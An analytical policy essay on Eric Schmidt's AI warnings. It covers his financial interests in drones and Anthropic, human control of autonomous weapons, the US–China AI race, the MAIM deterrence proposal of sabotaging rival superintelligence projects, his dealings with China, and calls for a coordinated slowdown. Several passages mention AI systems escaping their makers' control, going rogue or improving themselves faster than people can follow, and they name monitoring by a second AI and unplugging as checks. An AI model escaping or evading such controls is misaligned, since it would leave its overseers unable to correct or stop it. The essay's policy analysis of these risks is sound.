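Whether AI will kill a great many people does not depend on whether Schmidt owns a drone company, but his interests do affect how much weight others should give his warnings. A warning is good evidence to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet if there were no danger.

As an invented example, suppose Schmidt would be 90% likely to warn of catastrophe if the danger were real and 30% likely if it weren't. His warning should then triple your odds that the danger is real. If the prospect of profit raises the 30% to 80%, the warning should increase those odds by only an eighth. That is still an increase, so his drone company isn't a reason to conclude that the danger must be hype.

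Gizmodo went too far by also doubting that AI would soon surpass humans. In December 2024 its writer said that generative AI was "almost certainly not close to overtaking humans". The March 2025 article called the arrival of superintelligence "a big assumption", citing the blunders of leading models and badly written AI-generated job applications. Progress by late 2026 has badly undermined these doubts. The criticism of Schmidt's conflict of interest does not depend on them, and if anything it is stronger, because more capable AI makes his AI investments worth more.

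The largest of these may be in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to EconoTimes' *Eric Schmidt's Reported Anthropic Stake Worth Nearly $10 Billion* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that he had put tens of millions of dollars into its first big funding round in 2021. EconoTimes' *Eric Schmidt Joined Anthropic’s $124 Million Series A in 2021* (2026) notes that Anthropic has named him as an investor in that round but has not confirmed Bloomberg's estimate that he owns about 1%. If the estimate is right, this stake is worth far more than any drone order so far. It also fits Gizmodo's argument much better than the drones do, because a warning that AI is frighteningly powerful also implies that it is worth buying, and Anthropic presents itself as a developer that takes the danger seriously.

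Some of his statements fit this theory badly. At Harvard in October 2023, he named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as firms whose AI, without guardrails, could enable massive loss of life. He also said that governments would have to lead on regulation, according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*. This is an odd way to promote a company he partly owns, though mild regulation might not cost an established company much.

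Schmidt's remedies deserve more suspicion than his diagnosis because he makes money from the remedies, while plenty of people without his investments share the diagnosis. In October 2025, leading computer scientists and thousands of others signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Byrne pointed out that Hendrycks signed it, while Schmidt and Wang did not. Many of the people who share Schmidt's fear want to stop, so their agreement doesn't support his view that the United States should build faster. The case for cheap interceptors doesn't depend on his word, since soldiers in several countries have tried them.

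His defenders also cite his funding of AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences, the research charity he founded with his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for it in 2025. If he thought the danger was only a sales pitch, he would have little reason to pay scientists to study it. But the sum is about a thousandth of his reported stake in Anthropic, and equals what he put into D3, a fund for Ukrainian defense startups. The funding is weak evidence of his sincerity and doesn't show whether his remedies are good.

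### Human control of weapons

Critics also accuse Schmidt of inconsistency about whether a person must approve each use of force, which the military calls keeping a human "in the loop". The quotation that looks worst for him comes from the 2023 Harvard event, where he said AI-enabled war is so fast that you "don't have time for a human in the loop." The Harvard Gazette placed this in a passage about moral questions the United States would soon face, just after noting that current rules required human control. In that context, it reads as a prediction, and probably an uneasy one.

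Schmidt cited the same fact as a reason for worry in a conversation with Ernest Moniz, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. Patricia Jaworek of the initiative reports that Schmidt called a human in the loop a vital safeguard for drones as well as nuclear weapons. "Compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk," he said. He told PBS in December 2024 that people should keep meaningful control, and in March 2025 he and Wang argued that humans should always stay in the loop when AI helps with a decision.

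By 2026 his position had changed. He told Gardels that humans would be "on the loop" of future weapons systems, supervising them and stepping in when something looked wrong, "but not necessarily authorizing each individual shot". He said that when jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the drone either becomes useless or finishes the attack on its own, and that every serious military will choose the second. He still wants a human in the loop for nuclear weapons.

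In what he called a warning, Schmidt described an "asymmetry of restraint", in which a side that requires human approval for every shot loses soldiers to a side that doesn't. He doubted that democracies could maintain that restraint for long. He compared the situation to the First World War, when one side used poison gas and the other felt it had to do the same. But most major powers agreed in 1925 not to use gas, and the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely avoided using it on the battlefield. His example therefore gives some support to an international agreement on autonomous weapons. The commission he chaired had recommended against a global ban on them in a draft of its report, according to *Eric Schmidt*, a page of news summaries from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

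Schmidt's business makes it difficult to treat his warning as only a forecast. The Pentagon's notice of the May 2026 contract lists "autonomous targeting" among the features of Perennial's drones, though Scher adds that troops keep the authority to decide on lethal force. A Ukrainian brigade representative told *Ekonomichna Pravda* that Schmidt's exploding drones use AI to find and destroy targets. Autonomy matters fairly little for Merops, because a mistaken interception usually means losing a drone. But a Hornet carrying five kilograms of explosives that loses its link 150 kilometers from its operator fits the case he described to *Noema*, and his company will have a large influence on what it does next.

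## Whether the race with China is described fairly and fits his warnings

Schmidt argues that a side which holds back on weapons will lose to one that doesn't. He makes the same argument about AI in general, where the other side is nearly always China. In November 2017 he was already telling a think tank's summit that the American lead would last "over the next five years" and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to techyes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017).

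The NSCAI made a similar forecast while Schmidt chaired it. Congress had not named China when it set up the commission, but Northrop found more than 600 mentions of the country in the 2021 final report. The commission wrote that China had "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI within a decade, "if current trends do not change". Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who wrote a newsletter on Chinese AI, disagreed. He told Northrop in 2022 that there was an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities, that he saw "an enduring lead" for the United States, and that AI would not have a huge impact on security or the economy in the next decade.

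### Who is ahead

Late in 2026 the United States is still ahead, but only by months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Schmidt's own estimate was about six months in both May and October. He said in May that a year earlier he had thought it was one to two years. These comparisons of public models leave out anything the American labs haven't released, so the real gap may be larger.

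So far Ding has been right that China would not overtake the United States, though "enduring" overstates a lead of three to seven months. His other prediction looks much weaker now. Armies already buy thousands of AI-guided interceptors, and more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies think those companies may be close to automating AI research. The decade Ding was predicting doesn't end until 2032, but he would be right only if AI mattered much less from here on.

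The commission was right that AI would matter, and its forecast about China runs until 2031. Even then, the forecast will be hard to prove wrong, because it depended on current trends continuing and the commission set out to change them, partly by pressing for limits on the chips China could buy. If China never takes the lead, Schmidt can say the warning worked.

China's shortage of advanced chips is the best reason to doubt that it will take the lead soon. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese labs back, and that their best models trailed by "several months or more". Schmidt was gloomier, saying in May that limits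 on China's access to chips had worked for a while but were becoming less effective, because Chinese engineers were getting close to American results on much weaker hardware.

Justin Sherman, then a fellow at the Atlantic Council, objected to the word "race". He told Northrop that it made no sense to call China's use of AI awful and then say that America was racing China, because "in a race, two people are running to the same thing". One presentation to the commission, which EPIC obtained in its lawsuit, had partly attributed China's success to mass surveillance, which it called "a killer application for deep learning". A democracy shouldn't want to catch up with China if China's lead comes from surveillance.

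Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that the competition was ultimately about values. He pointed out that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use, and said America would compete by building AI on its own norms. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the commission wanted to copy China, but it doesn't show that the two countries have the same goal. Chan's testimony gives some reason to doubt that they do, since he describes Chinese national programs to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. But two companies can race for customers while selling quite different products, and Schmidt has often meant something like this kind of race. He told Northrop that the contest with China over technology platforms would be "the defining event of the rest of our lives globally".

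Sherman's objection is stronger against the idea that the race has a finish line. In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman thinks being first will matter only in some areas, while all countries share the danger of AI going rogue. If he is right, "winning" poorly describes what the United States should want from the most dangerous systems, the ones Schmidt warns about.

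### Whether opposing delay contradicts the warning

The complaint that Schmidt's race undermines his own warning can be written out as an argument:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Making it safe takes time.
3. Schmidt opposes measures that would buy time, because China would gain from them.
4. So he is making the catastrophe he warns about more likely.

Schmidt has accepted the first premise since 2023, but the most damaging quotation is from December 2021, when he said of AI regulation, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens", and added that China wasn't stopping anything because of regulation. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, published in April 2024, presents this as using fear of China to avoid regulation. The remark looks complacent now, but he wasn't yet warning that AI could kill people in large numbers, so he wasn't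 contradicting himself.

His statements in 2023 are harder to defend. In May he warned that AI was an existential danger that might kill a great many people, but he also said that the companies developing it should set the limits on it, because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). By October he was saying that governments would have to lead, so he held both positions for up to five months.

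The second premise holds only for some precautions. A company can monitor its AI systems while it keeps building, and Schmidt's favorite remedy, a second AI that watches the first, needn't delay anything if it works. But he is most frightened of AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. In that case people would mostly need time, and his advice to think about unplugging such a system is advice to stop.

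On the third premise, he clearly opposed the proposed 2023 pause because of China, but he may have exaggerated how much it would have reduced the American lead. If that lead was at least the one to two years he still estimated in 2025, a six-month pause would have cut it by a quarter to a half, assuming China kept going at full speed. Today the same pause would eliminate the six-month lead he describes. His objection is therefore stronger now than when he made it, at least against a pause that only Americans observe.

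Even with all three premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone can coherently believe, as many worried people do, that AI is terribly dangerous and that slowing down unilaterally would be worse, because somebody less careful would then build it first. But a lead makes a catastrophe less likely only if the leader eventually uses some of it to slow down and take more care, and Schmidt rarely says when that would be. If the leader never does, the lead does nothing about an AI system that escapes its makers' control, and those makers could as easily be American as Chinese. I think this is a real gap in his position, but not a contradiction.

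### The superintelligence paper

Schmidt came closest to filling this gap in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that proposed MAIM. A few months earlier, a congressional advisory commission on China had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued against such an American project to build superintelligence. The project would need enormous data centers, which China would almost certainly detect. China would try to stop the project rather than wait for the United States to gain permanent power over it or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, and the attempt could start a war.

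MAIM turns this expected reaction into a deterrent. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would begin with spying and could move on to covert sabotage, such as hacking the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Since wrecking such a project should be much easier than completing one, no state could count on finishing first, so none would have good reason to try. "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that the major powers were already more or less in this position. It proposed making the situation stable by having states explain in advance how they would escalate, keep data centers away from cities, and accept some inspection.

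In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that states may not be able to see a rival's progress well enough. Satellites can find a big data center, but they can't show that somebody inside has discovered a much better algorithm. A state might fail to act in time, or attack a harmless project. The paper proposes to solve this largely through espionage, which would have to be very good.

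Thom Shanker, a former journalist, raised much the same problem with Schmidt at the AI+ Expo in May 2026. He recalled the Cold War missile gap and asked what happens to deterrence when neither side can count the other's AI. According to *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talk, Schmidt talked about robots, the history of AI and the need for battlefield data from Ukraine, and did not return to deterrence. The answer was disappointing, because a critic of Schmidt's own paper could have asked the same question.

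The comparison with nuclear weapons is also loose. Nuclear deterrence mostly discourages states from using weapons they already have. Under MAIM, a state would attack first to stop a rival from developing advanced AI. This threat only deters if leaders believe it, and a leader might reasonably doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear power's data centers over a training run.

Still, the paper marks a real change in one respect. Schmidt had spent years telling Americans to win, and here he argued that trying to win the largest prize outright could be disastrous. The change was narrower than some of the coverage implied. The paper combined deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and with a program to make America more competitive, including in chips, while Fortune (2025) described it as a case for collaboration and openness "instead of a high-stakes race". Two months before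 the paper, Schmidt had written in the Washington Post that the United States should invest in open-source AI to answer the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Since then, Schmidt has called both for winning the race and for international cooperation. In his June 2025 Expo speech, Goldman reported, he described a rival that was only about six months behind, feared it would never catch up once progress became steep enough, and might bomb data centers. Within a year he was saying that China was about six months behind. That is the same gap as in his scenario, which makes his March 2026 advice to do "whatever it takes" to win look strange. He had been more careful in Shanghai in July 2025, when he called for countries to agree on whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own, according to Yicai's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025).

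### His dealings with China

Schmidt was chairing the NSCAI in 2019 when a nonprofit that he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that passes its money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm. The Tech Transparency Project found the investment in tax filings. Hillhouse had started a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and it led an investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use. In 2021, the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and cited it as an example of what the West was competing against. The nonprofit that made the investment also runs the SCSP.

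This investment is embarrassing, but it explains little about his warnings. The money belonged to a charity and was less than a thousandth of Schmidt's fortune. The investment had not made a profit either, since it was valued at a little over $16 million in the most recent filing the watchdog group cited. Investors in such a fund don't normally choose the companies it buys. A stake in Chinese AI would also give its owner a reason to play down the threat from China, and Schmidt was doing the opposite.

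The group's emails about a trip to Beijing raise a better question, which is whether Schmidt used the commission's staff for private purposes. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures asked the commission's research director to suggest people Schmidt could meet there about AI "in a personal capacity". The director was "happy to help out", and the Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including writing a page on interesting companies in Beijing. Special government employees may not use government staff for private purposes. The emails don't show whom the commission's staff suggested. As chair of a commission on AI, Schmidt had good official reasons to meet people in Chinese AI, but the help looks improper because his own office described the meetings as personal.

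Schmidt left for Beijing on November 19, two weeks after the commission sent Congress an interim report warning about strategic competition with China. He had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, who now ran a firm investing in Chinese AI. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to her center at Tsinghua University, he told her that Americans ought to regard China as a competitor rather than an enemy, and let it develop AI.

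Critics can read this as hypocrisy, since he sounds alarmed before Congress and friendly with investors in Beijing. His defenders can reply that he has called China a competitor rather than an enemy for seven years, up to the October 2026 remarks that China Daily reported, and that he says the same to American audiences. It isn't hypocritical to meet the people you compete with, and someone who fears an AI war should know them.

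His tone does change with the audience. In May 2023 he told a House committee that "the future of free societies" was at stake. His support for restricting chips is a larger problem for his defenders. Schmidt said at the 2026 Expo that while on the commission he had worked hard, with both the Trump and Biden administrations, to restrict China's access to AI hardware, and that he strongly supported the policy. That is hard to reconcile with telling a former Chinese official in 2019 that America should let China develop AI, and the conflict is better evidence of two-facedness than the $17 million. He may have wanted to restrict only the most advanced or military uses, or he may have changed his mind after the trip. If neither is true, he told his hosts what they wanted to hear.

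### Open models and the calls to slow down

In June 2026 a clip of Schmidt complaining about Chinese AI spread on Chinese social media. Sina's *谷歌前 CEO：我不喜欢中国 AI，因为他们开源，不能被我们控制* (2026) reported him as saying that he disliked Chinese AI because it was open source and "we" couldn't control it, and dated the remark to a November 2025 podcast. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) traced it to the May 2026 Expo, which is almost certainly right because the transcript of his talk there contains the remark. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) posted the talk on May 13 and listed the race with China and DeepSeek among its topics.

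Schmidt's wording was milder than the headlines. He said he liked having a real competitor but disliked China's effort to spread its technology around the world as open source, which left it mostly uncontrolled. ITHome reported him as saying it was outside the control of the US or anyone else. The transcript seems to have been translated into English from another language (it gives the price of a data center in yen), so its exact wording is unreliable. But later in the talk he explained that a terrorist could take an open model and make it more dangerous, whereas the police at least know whom to call about a closed American one.

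That worry is reasonable and fits the paper's concern with terrorists. But it applies equally to American open models, and the year before, Schmidt had urged the United States to invest in open-source AI. He also said in May that he preferred AI with American values and that most of the world's models could end up Chinese. So part of his complaint is about influence, and the Chinese headlines were partly fair.

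In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories accepted part of Schmidt's 2023 argument, that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) noted that some experts want a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that by September the industry was openly divided over a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was among those calling for one.

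No statement by Schmidt for or against these calls has come to light. His closest remarks came in May, before the letter, when he said that many parties needed to agree on limits for powerful AI and welcomed the Trump administration's interest in the problem. But he worried that a country that had built something better would break the agreement, as members of the oil cartel OPEC do. Verification is meant to catch that kind of cheating. A slowdown that China also observed, and that inspectors could check, would remove most of the reason he gave for opposing the pause in 2023. If he opposed such a slowdown too, the charge that he cares more about the race than about the danger would be much harder to answer.
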